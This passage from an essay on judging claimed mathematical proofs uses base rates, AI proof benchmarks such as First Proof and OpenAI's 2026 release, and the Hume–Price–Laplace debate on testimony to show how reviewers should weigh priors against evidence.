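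Errors by language models also don't resemble the errors that experts learned to notice. Terence Tao observed that flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface, and that their mistakes are hard to find but turn out to be stupid ones that no human would make (reported in The Decoder, *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*). Experienced referees partly rely on clumsy writing as a sign of clumsy thinking. When the writing is always fluent, this instinct will lead them to accept flawed proofs.

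Some signs that seem to be about content have also become easy to imitate. In the comments under the 2008 post, Aaronson added an eleventh warning sign, that the authors never discuss the barriers that stopped earlier attempts or how their approach overcomes them. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* lists a similar one, that no genuine expert appears in the acknowledgments. A model can write a confident section on barriers for any manuscript. Such a section was weak evidence even before AI, since Blum's paper had one and Deolalikar's had a competent account of the difficulties. Chaitin's experience in 2025 suggests that acknowledgments and testimonials are no more reliable.

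Rewriting a paper doesn't change what its argument implies, so a proof that works just as well for 2SAT will still do so afterward. The reviewer has to carry out the substitution itself, whereas in 2008 it might have taken an author's silence on the matter as a bad sign and a discussion of it as a good one. This should suit an AI reviewer in one respect, because the check depends on knowing many old theorems, and a model has been trained on more of them than any referee has read. Williams's algorithm had been in print for twenty years when *Frontiers of Computer Science* accepted a theorem that the algorithm contradicts. A referee who knew the algorithm needed only to compare two exponents to notice the conflict.

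## Has AI changed how often such claims are right?

AI has greatly changed how often such claims are right, but the change depends on the source. In 2026, a few AI systems run by people who could check their output solved famous problems at an unprecedented rate. Over the same period, anyone with an AI subscription could produce a polished but wrong proof in minutes. A single base rate for claimed proofs now averages over both groups, so a reviewer needs to know who or what produced a proof before applying a base rate to it.

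### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It therefore released manuscripts on about 9% of the problems. This solving rate is different from the base rate, which is the share of released proofs that are correct. If every released proof were correct, the base rate would be 100%, even with a solving rate of 9%.

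Some of the 372 claims are also smaller than they look. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems, about 234, as fully solved and said it had settled special cases of another 27%. Only ten of the proofs came with prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong proofs the model presented as correct along the way.

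OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI keeps a public history of such changes. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

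Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and adding the repairs brings it to 2.4%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 97.6% are right. An error enters this count only after somebody has found it, so the count gives a lower bound. If $e$ is the share of manuscripts with an error and $d$ is the share of those errors that readers have found so far, then

$$\text{observed error rate} = e \times d.$$

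The true error rate would be about 5% if readers had found half of the errors by 10 October, and about 24% if they had found a tenth. They had only four days to read 722 research manuscripts, one of them 199 pages long, and Kempe's mistake about map colouring went unnoticed for eleven years. But 42% of the proofs came with complete code for a computer to check, which makes the higher figures less likely.

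The 17 corrections tallied by Leech and colleagues are a minimum, because the tally stops at 10 October and readers kept finding problems after that. At the end of November, for example, Torres (2026) pointed out in *No. 036* that the computer had checked a slightly different theorem from the one stated in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication.

Errors in a release like this also don't occur independently. One wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts because two of them depended on the third. A more important case is the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions, which is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release. If each of the three manuscripts independently had a 95% chance of being right, the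 whole proof would have about an 86% chance.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, is at the other end. The model proved that the relevant solutions are never more than a certain distance from the line where Riemann expected all of them to be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have since worked through the argument and found it to be a surprising combination of known ideas. A reviewer who gave this proof the same prior as a manuscript from the release that no specialist had opened would be ignoring a lot of information.

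### First Proof

Measuring a real base rate requires grading every proof, including those nobody would have announced. The First Proof project does this. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, AI systems attempt them, and experts referee the results. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and observed in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

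The second batch had that review. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each a single attempt and 24 hours, and replaced the systems' names with animal names. Thirty referees graded the solutions in June, with two or three reading each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if the referee was so confident a competent mathematician could fix it that the fix would not need checking.

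Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. So 17 passed, or 44%. At least four of the rejected solutions were openly partial. Without those four, 17 of 35 passed, or 49%.

A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to twelve pages. This time a wrong answer could receive a negative score, while a blank one received zero. First Proof (2026) introduced this rule to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores by system, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used.

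| Batch | System | Main underlying model | Solutions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 |
| June 2026 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June 2026 | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
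| October 2026 | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| October 2026 | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 5 |
| October 2026 | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

ProofCouncil has only nine solutions in June because of a technical failure on one problem. That is why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as six or seven out of ten. Siege has five in October because it declined to answer the other five.

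The October total is 23 correct out of 45, or 51%, slightly higher than in June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes are also reasons not to compare the totals, as is the change in the mix of systems. Leaving out Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, would raise the October figure to 66%. The results for individual systems are much more informative than either total. Three of the October systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they scored 4, 7 and 9. Knowing the model therefore isn't enough to set a base rate, because a proof from the same model could be probably wrong or very probably right depending on the software around it.

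None of these rates applies directly to famous problems. Every First Proof problem had a short proof that was already known, while nobody knows in advance whether a famous problem has a proof within reach. The organisers also ran the systems without a human picking the best results. By contrast, OpenAI released papers on fewer than a tenth of the problems it posed, and a specialist might run a system for months and announce one theorem. Such selection could raise the share of correct proofs well above First Proof's figures, if the people selecting can tell good proofs from bad ones.

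The referees' reports also help show where incorrect AI proofs fail. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, often citing "standard arguments". On a metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem, supposedly from an earlier paper by the problem's author, that was essentially the statement it had to prove. In a rejected proof about a random equation, the same system cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The organisers thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding this mistake.

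### Counting problems instead of proofs

Base rates for famous problems need a different kind of count. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and looks at when mathematicians or AI systems resolved each one. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the AI results weren't mainly lucky counterexamples.

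This count covers solved problems but not wrong claims about the same problems, so it doesn't directly give a base rate. At most 31 of these problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or just under one a year. Then 32 were solved in half a year, a pace of 64 a year, which is about seventy times the earlier rate. If each solved problem represents one correct claim, the total number of claims would also have had to grow seventyfold for the share of correct claims to stay the same.

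It is hard to say how much the number of claims has grown. Aaronson's impression in 2025 was that claims about P versus NP had gone from weekly to daily, a sevenfold increase. If claims about the other problems grew as much, and nothing changed in 2026, the overall share of correct claims rose about tenfold. Claims presumably grew faster in 2026, so the share may have risen less. A reviewer still using a 2025 rate for all claims about famous problems is probably too pessimistic, but a tenfold increase would only raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

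The list is also limited because it relies on how often papers mention a problem, which measures fame and is only loosely related to difficulty. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare problems by importance, and gets a different list. Its October edition marks 11 of the 500 as having disputed claims and 6 as having claims under review, so the number of solved problems on any such list depends on when the compiler accepts a solution. The recent pace may not last either, because the 32 problems solved first were probably the easiest of the hundred for AI systems. That would make the next claim about one of the remaining 68 less likely to be right than the pace suggests.

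### Everyone else's proofs

Figures for other claims are much poorer. Journal rejection rates wouldn't settle the question, because journals also reject correct papers they find uninteresting. One sign of the volume is arXiv's cap on preprints, which was among the headlines in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) in October. But a cap limits how much people post and doesn't show how much of it is wrong.

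Left to Solve is a public site that invites anyone to point an AI agent at any of 57,410 open problems, and uses a proof checker to decide which results count. Press coverage on 1 December put the number of solved problems at 2,616. But Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) notes that thousands of the accepted submissions still needed someone to judge them, and that many had already turned out to address the wrong question. The proof in such a submission can be correct even though the claim to have solved the problem is false. The base rate therefore depends on whether the reviewer is asked if the proof is correct or if it solves the problem.

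Amateurs with chatbots sometimes succeed. In April 2026 Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem Paul Erdős posed in the 1960s about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Price didn't know the problem's history. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that one prompt produced a correct proof by a method that specialists had overlooked. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman, who had tried to prove the same result, called the raw output "actually quite poor", and experts had to work out what it meant.

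By most of the usual signs, that proof looked not worth reading. It got attention because Price first sent it to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate who had worked on such problems with him before, and Barreto took it to experts. Price also says he habitually gives the model Erdős problems, so this success came from an unknown number of attempts. If someone else does the same with the same model but sends every output straight to a journal, a far smaller share of their claims will be correct.

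### One claim in three reference classes

A base rate comes from a reference class, the set of past claims that a reviewer treats as similar to the new one. Every claim belongs to many such sets, which can have very different rates, and nothing in the claim itself determines which set is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reviewer who saw Alpöge's announcement of 20 November 2026 before anyone had checked the code would have faced this problem.

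The broadest class is all claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. None had been accepted before that day. Suppose there had been 500. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success after $s$ successes in $n$ trials as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is a simple way to avoid concluding that the chance is exactly zero. With no successes in 500 trials, the estimate is 1 in 502, or about 0.2%.

Claims by specialists working with AI should be right far more often, because specialists have reputations to lose and can check much of what a model gives them. But there are very few such claims, and people remember the successes better than the failures. The cases also aren't independent. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a claimed solution to a second million-dollar problem the same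 month. A reviewer might put the rate at 30%, but only as a guess.

The third class is the output of a named system, in this case Claude. In the October batch of First Proof, Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted five solutions and got three right. By Laplace's rule, this small sample gives an estimated chance of 4 in 7, or about 57%, that the next solution is right.

If the reviewer from the earlier worked example, with a likelihood ratio of 9, reads the proof and accepts it, the probability that the proof is correct rises from 0.2% to just under 2%, from 30% to 79%, or from 57% to 92%, depending on which class supplies the prior. Choosing the third class over the first multiplies the prior odds by nearly 670, while the reviewer's acceptance multiplies them by only 9.

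It is tempting to say that the narrowest class is always best. A narrower class usually contains more similar cases, but there are fewer of them, and five short problems with known solutions are a weak guide to the Riemann hypothesis. One common compromise is to let the broad class count as a certain number of extra cases:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{s + k\,p_0}{n + k}$$

Here $s$ and $n$ are the successes and trials in the narrow class, $p_0$ is the rate in the broad class, and $k$ is the number of trials the broad rate counts as. With Siege's 3 out of 5 and a broad rate of 0.2%, the estimate is 43% if $k$ is 2, 20% if $k$ is 10 and 3% if $k$ is 100. The reviewer still has to choose $k$. The right value depends on how much a proof from this system still resembles the old failures, which people disagree about. An honest reviewer would probably give the range of estimates and name the classes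 used.

Narrow classes also have a practical weakness, because anyone can say that a proof came from a particular system and that an expert has checked it. Unless the reviewer can confirm this, the proof should get a prior closer to that of the broad class, since most people who submit wrong proofs could say the same.

### August and November

Claims about the Riemann hypothesis tested these classes twice in 2026. On 10 August Anthropic announced a paper by an unreleased version of Claude, and two days later Howlett's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* corrected the idea that AI had proved the hypothesis. The paper was about something that sounds similar. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant solutions lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because 100% of an infinite collection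 can still leave exceptions.

Anthropic had not claimed a proof, and the mathematician James Maynard praised its restraint. The false claim was in other people's versions of the news. Someone who dismissed those versions because claims about the Riemann hypothesis are always wrong would have been right in August, but the same reasoning would have led to the wrong answer in November. Checking the paper's stated result would have given the right answer in August without a base rate.

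The August paper also seemed to provide the ideal reference class, the same family of models working on the same problem. Anthropic had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Howlett it quickly gave up and turned to the easier question. The narrowest class available therefore had a record of one attempt and no proof, and that record was out of date within fifteen weeks.

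## What does probability theory say about extraordinary claims?

A reviewer who starts from a low prior, such as 1 in 1,000, needs to know how much evidence should overcome it. Philosophers and mathematicians worked on this problem in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they argued about whether to believe reports of miracles. They asked when a fallible report can outweigh a long run of contrary experience, and most of their results also apply to a fallible verdict on a proof.

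### Hume's maxim

The best-known answer comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's essay "Of Miracles", published in 1748 as part of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so all past experience counts against it. The evidence for a miracle is the testimony of witnesses, who sometimes lie or make mistakes. Hume proposed weighing the improbability of the miracle against the improbability of false testimony, and believing a witness only if the falsehood of the testimony "would be more miraculous, than the event which he relates". In the second part of the essay, Hume added that no miracle in history had enough witnesses of sufficient sense and integrity to meet this standard.

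Hume used no mathematics, but the maxim is easy to put into odds. Let $M$ be the event and $t$ the report of it, and read the vertical bar as "if". The report makes the event more likely than not when

$$\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(t \mid M)}{P(t \mid \text{not } M)} > 1.$$

If the event is rare and the witness would almost certainly report it if it happened, this simplifies to $P(t \mid \text{not } M) < P(M)$, which means that a false report has to be less likely than the event. For a claimed proof, $M$ means that the proof is correct and $t$ means that the reviewer accepts it. When 1 claim in 1,000 is correct, this is the limit from the earlier worked example, about one false acceptance per 1,100 wrong proofs.

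Earman (2000), in *Hume's Abject Failure*, argues that Hume's maxim is empty. On Earman's translation, Hume says only that testimony makes a miracle credible if it makes the miracle more likely than not, which nobody disputed. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, replies that Hume was comparing how often a kind of testimony is wrong with how rare a kind of event is, and that people can estimate the two separately.

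People often get that comparison wrong. Millican imagines a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people guess far higher because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified this mistake as the base rate fallacy. An AI reviewer would commit it by reporting that an accepted proof is 99.9% likely to be correct because it passes only 0.1% of wrong proofs. So the maxim seems useful in practice, even if it is a tautology on the best reading of Hume. But comparing a general error rate with the rarity of the event gives the wrong answer in a large class of cases.

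### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767), part of which Earman reprints. Price pointed out that we constantly believe reports of events that are much less likely than a mistake in the report. Newspapers mostly print unusual things, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or lightning killing someone. Suppose a newspaper gets such stories right two times in three. Each event is rarer than an error by the newspaper, so a reader who applied Hume's maxim in the simplest way would reject every story and be wrong about two in three.

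A lottery makes the reason clear. Say there are a million tickets and one winner, and a newspaper prints the wrong number 1% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the losing tickets. It reports that ticket 620,417 won. The prior for that ticket is one in a million, and the newspaper's error rate is ten thousand times higher. But to print this number falsely, the newspaper would have to make a mistake and also hit on this ticket out of 999,999 wrong ones, which has a chance of about one in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore

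$$\frac{0.99}{0.01 / 999{,}999} \approx 99 \text{ million}.$$

The prior odds of 1 to 999,999 become posterior odds of 99 to 1, so the report is 99% likely to be true. The size of the lottery makes no difference, because with ten times as many tickets, the prior would be ten times lower but this particular mistake would also be ten times less likely.

A low prior alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a report, because its credibility also depends on how likely that particular report would be if it were false. Millican accepts that this is a serious problem for Hume, and cites a BBC announcement that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the 1967 Grand National. Even listeners who thought that one announcement in twenty contained a mistake were right to believe it.

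But Price took the point too far. He held that if nobody means to deceive, a witness who is right nine times in ten makes any event 90% likely, however improbable it was before. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed in 1814 that this is false, using the example of an urn that contains 999 black balls and one white one. If a witness who is right nine times in ten says that the ball drawn was white, the chance that it was white is 9 in 1,008, or about 0.9%. A witness who is wrong about a black ball can only say "white", so all the false reports about black balls are the same, whereas in the lottery false reports are spread over a million numbers.

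A verdict of just "correct" or "incorrect" on a proof is like the urn case, because a reviewer who misjudges a wrong proof can only call it "correct". Laplace's numbers are the same as those in the earlier worked example of a reviewer, so the answer is the same. The lottery is the wrong model for a reviewer's verdict, so it doesn't support the claim that any proof accepted by a reviewer with a 10% error rate is 90% likely to be correct.

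More detailed reports can be more like the lottery case. Suppose a proof depends on the claim that there are exactly 48,611 cases, and a reviewer who hasn't seen that number counts them and gets 48,611. Even if the reviewer had a 10% chance of miscounting, the match would be very strong evidence for the number, because a miscount could have given almost any other number. The match supports only that step, and the rest of the proof may still be wrong.

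### What fame does to the prior

Price also knew that errors are often not spread evenly. People would readily believe that ticket 1,500 came out first in a lottery but would hesitate if they heard it was ticket 1, although both are equally likely. Someone inventing a story is much more likely to choose number 1. Laplace calculated how much such a preference matters, using a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a witness who deceives one time in ten. If the witness announces that number 79 has won, the announcement is 90% likely to be true when the witness has no favourite number, but only 7.5% likely when the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one out of nine lies.

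Famous problems attract false proofs in much the same way. People could claim to have proved any of countless theorems, but wrong proofs are concentrated on a few, because hardly anyone hopes to become famous by proving an obscure lemma. Fame also attracts capable people, who produce some correct proofs. But people mostly stop claiming to have solved a problem once they accept a solution, while any number of wrong proofs can come before it. The ratio of wrong proofs to right ones therefore probably rises with a problem's fame.

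Let $N$ be the number of wrong proofs that a problem attracts for each right one. A claim picked at random then has a prior probability of $1/(N+1)$ of being right, or about 1% if $N$ is 100. Suppose the proof has some feature that is 20 times as common among right proofs as among wrong ones. The odds that it is right rise from 1:100 to 20:100, a probability of about 17%, so five out of six claims with this feature are still wrong.

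The same feature would be almost conclusive for an ordinary published theorem. By Lamport's estimate, $N$ is about a half for those theorems, so the feature gives odds of 40 to 1.

| Wrong proofs per right one ($N$) | Prior | With a feature 20 times as common in right proofs | With a feature 1,000 times as common in right proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 98% | 99.95% |
| 10 | 9% | 67% | 99% |
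| 100 | 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

As in the earlier calibration example, a reviewer tuned on ordinary papers will be much too confident in claimed proofs of famous problems, even if it recognises good features equally well in both kinds of paper.

Fame also has the opposite effect, because famous claims get more readers. Suppose experts find the fault in 95% of the wrong proofs of some famous problem within a month, and never report a fault in a right one. Surviving the month then gives a likelihood ratio of 100/5, or 20, in the proof's favour, even if nobody has certified it. These numbers are invented, but experts took only about a week to find serious faults in Deolalikar's manuscript on P versus NP. Survival is very weak evidence for an obscure paper that nobody reads, or for a famous claim in its first few hours. A reviewer should find out whether anyone competent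 has looked for errors before counting a lack of objections in a proof's favour.

### How many witnesses are enough?

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one. If $n$ reviewers accept a proof, each with the same likelihood ratio, and their errors are independent, then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^n.$$

The reviewer from the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 9. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, one acceptance makes the proof 0.9% likely to be correct, two make it 7.5% likely, three 42% and four 87%.

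Early attempts at this calculation left out the prior. An anonymous 1699 paper in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society gave a rule for combining witnesses. If one witness provides half of full certainty, a second provides half of what is missing, and so on, so ten witnesses provide 1,023/1,024 of full certainty. The rule would give the same result for a resurrection as for the paper's own examples, a gift of £1,200 and the arrival of a ship.

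In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles* (1838), Charles Babbage included the prior and used the result against Hume. He imagined independent witnesses who are each right 99 times in 100. Two of them will agree on a falsehood once in 10,000 times, and six of them once in a trillion. Babbage put the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to 1, so six witnesses agreeing on a falsehood would be five times less likely than the miracle.

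Babbage admitted that this was only a popular illustration. The full calculation, which the Victorian Web reproduces, assumes a trillion past deaths without a resurrection and witnesses who tell one falsehood for every ten truths. Each witness then multiplies the odds by ten, so thirteen are enough to make the resurrection more likely than not. Babbage used a stricter standard from Hume, which requires twenty-five witnesses because the chance that they are all wrong must be smaller than the original chance of the miracle.

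Earman shows that each witness only needs to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Babbage had made the stronger assumption that witnesses are right more often than they are wrong. For instance, a very lenient reviewer might pass 90% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Eighteen independent acceptances from such reviewers would make a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 more likely right than wrong.

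Agreement is also worth more when there were many ways to disagree. Laplace considered two witnesses, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%, who both say that number 2 came out of an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, they are 95% likely to be right. If it held a hundred, they are 99.95% likely to be right, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely choose the same wrong number. Similarly, two reviewers who separately point to the same line of a 300-line proof have given much better evidence of an error than two who merely say that the proof is wrong. (This is weaker if the line has an obvious misprint that would attract any reader's attention.)

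All of these results depend on the reviewers' verdicts being independent once we know whether the proof is correct. Among wrong proofs, knowing that one reviewer passed a proof must not change the chance that another will pass it, and the same must hold among correct proofs. Good reviewers can meet this condition and still often agree, because they are reacting to the same proof. But the condition is unlikely to be quite true even of reviewers who have never communicated. Some mistakes are harder to see than others, so if one reviewer has passed a wrong proof, the next is more likely than average to pass it too.

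Even a small share of mistakes that all reviewers miss greatly limits how much their agreement can raise a claim's probability. Suppose 2% of wrong proofs contain a mistake that every reviewer misses, perhaps because they all learned the same false lemma from the same textbook. However many reviewers there are, at least 2% of wrong proofs will pass all of them, and at most 100% of correct proofs will, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous acceptance can't exceed 100/2, or 50. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 then can't get above about 5%, even with a thousand reviewers, whereas four independent ones would have taken it to 87%. In general, if every reviewer misses the mistakes in a share $c$ of wrong proofs, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous acceptance is at most $1/c$.

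The reviewers' individual error rates don't determine $c$. If each reviewer passes 10% of wrong proofs, $c$ could be anything from zero to 10%. Measuring it requires giving the same wrong proofs to several reviewers and counting how often they all pass the same one. A later section covers how often AI reviewers do this, along with their other error rates. Without that count, multiplying likelihood ratios gives a likely upper limit on how strong the evidence from agreement is, and that limit is often far above the true value.

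Babbage excluded collusion, conceding that too few facts about it were available to treat it mathematically. But the cap in the last example arises without collusion, and Earman describes a real case. Many people who say that aliens abducted them draw similar pictures of their captors, and Earman takes the similarity as evidence of the influence of television and other media, not of aliens. He writes that hundreds of millions more such reports wouldn't persuade him, though pieces of a flying saucer would help. The comparable step for a claimed proof is to stop adding reviewers of the same kind and use a check that is likely to fail in different ways. For example, if everyone so far has read the argument line by line, the next reviewer could look for a false consequence of it.

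### Was Hume's argument a failure?

Earman's most serious charge against Hume is that his view makes the prior probability of a miracle exactly zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise because zero times anything is zero. Earman reads Hume as holding that when experience has been completely uniform, we should be certain that it will continue. Scientists don't reason like this. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, but they still run experiments to look for it. Price had made a similar point about a die of unknown construction. If it lands on the same face a million times, we should expect that face on the next throw, but we can't be certain of it.

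Millican thinks Earman has misread Hume, and cites a 1761 letter in which Hume wrote that proofs from experience come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one. Hume also allowed that sufficiently widespread and consistent testimony could establish that the whole earth had been dark for eight days, which is hard to reconcile with giving such an event a prior probability of zero.

Other passages support Earman. Hume said he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died and come back to rule for three more years, even if her physicians and all of parliament agreed that she had. If people used such a story to support a new religion, he thought sensible readers should reject it "without farther examination". Until 1768, he also claimed in the essay that testimony for a miracle could never amount to a probability. He then changed this to say that it never had. Price's reply had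 appeared the year before, but Earman thinks it is unclear whether it prompted the change.

Vanderburgh (2005) offers a more radical defence of Hume in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, arguing that Hume's notion of evidential probability was never the mathematical one, so it is unfair to fault him for breaking mathematical rules. That may be right as history, but the defence doesn't apply to a reviewer's measured error rates, which are frequencies and so follow the ordinary rules of probability.

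A prior of zero is a mistake, and for judging proofs this matters more than which reading of Hume is correct. In the lottery example, the newspaper report raises a prior of one in a million to 99%, but it would leave a prior of zero unchanged. Few reviewers would admit to a prior of zero, but a reviewer has one in practice if nothing that a manuscript could contain would change its verdict. An impossibility theorem, such as Wantzel's on trisecting the angle, can justify that attitude, but a record of failures can't, no matter how long it is.

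Hume's example of an Indian prince shows another way a long record can mislead. The prince had lived only in a hot climate and refused to believe that water could freeze. Hume first wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", and later added a note that people in Sumatra, who have never seen Muscovy in winter, can't be sure what water does there. Earman objects that this concession is hard to limit, since all reasoning from experience goes from conditions we have observed to others we haven't.

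That objection seems right, but some changes in conditions are obviously more relevant than others. A reviewer who fully trusted the pre-2026 record of failed proofs when judging a proof by an AI system from late 2026 would be reasoning like the prince.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979. In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) traces the idea to Laplace and Hume. Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which has let people use the slogan against almost any claim they dislike.

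The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is true as a statement about likelihood ratios. Suppose a reviewer wants to be 90% sure before calling a proof correct, which means posterior odds of 9 to 1. If there are $N$ wrong proofs for each right one, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of $9N$. That is 4.5 for an ordinary published theorem ($N = 0.5$), 900 if $N$ is 100, and 9,000 if $N$ is 1,000. Requiring more evidence for a famous claim isn't unfair to its author, because the reviewer applies the same 90% standard to every claim and the famous one starts with a lower prior probability.

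An extraordinary claim doesn't need a special kind of evidence, though people sometimes take the slogan to mean that. In the lottery example, one line in an ordinary newspaper had a likelihood ratio of 99 million. Deming agrees that no special kind is needed, and defines extraordinary evidence as an extraordinarily large number of observations. The number of observations isn't quite the right measure, because a single observation can be enough if it would almost never occur by mistake, and a thousand acceptances by reviewers who share a blind spot may be weaker evidence than two by reviewers who don't.

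A reviewer who won't believe a proof of a famous problem without a famous author, a revolutionary method or a prizewinner's endorsement is asking for a special kind of evidence. Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality had none of these, and Richards recognised that it was right simply by reading it. Ordinary reading can provide extraordinary evidence if the reader's false accept rate on proofs of that kind is low enough. Whether it is low enough has to be established separately, since the reader may feel certain either way.

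Deming would reserve the word "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of existing evidence directly contradicts. By that definition the Riemann hypothesis itself was never an extraordinary claim, though the record of earlier manuscripts claiming to prove it counted against each new one. Before November 2026, a claimed counterexample would have been more surprising than a claimed proof. It could also have been much easier to establish, because if the zero was within reach of a computer, anyone with suitable software could have checked whether it was off the critical line.

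## Does reading the proof make the base rate irrelevant?

Many mathematicians would say that base rates matter only to people who haven't read the proof, because other people's failures don't affect whether each step follows from the earlier ones. But someone who reads a wrong proof and misses the error also comes away convinced, so being convinced doesn't settle whether the proof is correct. Most, but not all, of this disagreement depends on how often the reader accepts wrong proofs.

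### Screening off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued for ignoring the record in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Arthur hears a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent make equally surprising claims about rocks. With nothing else to go on, Arthur gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Both then give full and equally good technical arguments, and Arthur checks the references and finds that they hold. If Arthur can follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a minor advantage.

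One piece of evidence screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time while it runs. If you know only that it's night, the pavement has a 9% chance of being slippery. If you can see that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and the time no longer matters:

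$$P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{sprinkler}, \text{night}) = P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{sprinkler}).$$

In the same way, an author's record is evidence about a theorem only because good authors tend to have good arguments. Someone who already knows that the argument is good can ignore the record, along with the base rate of any other class the proof belongs to.

This is correct as far as it goes, because a valid proof makes its theorem true regardless of past failures. But a reader can't see validity the way you can see a sprinkler. Suppose you only hear a hiss, which you would hear 90% of the time with the sprinkler on and 10% of the time with it off. At night, the hiss raises the odds that the sprinkler is on from 1:9 to even, so the pavement has a 45% chance of being slippery. If the sprinkler never runs by day, the same hiss at noon is no evidence about the pavement. The hiss therefore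 doesn't screen off the time. A reader's impression that a proof is valid is also imperfect evidence, so it doesn't screen off the base rate unless it is almost never wrong.

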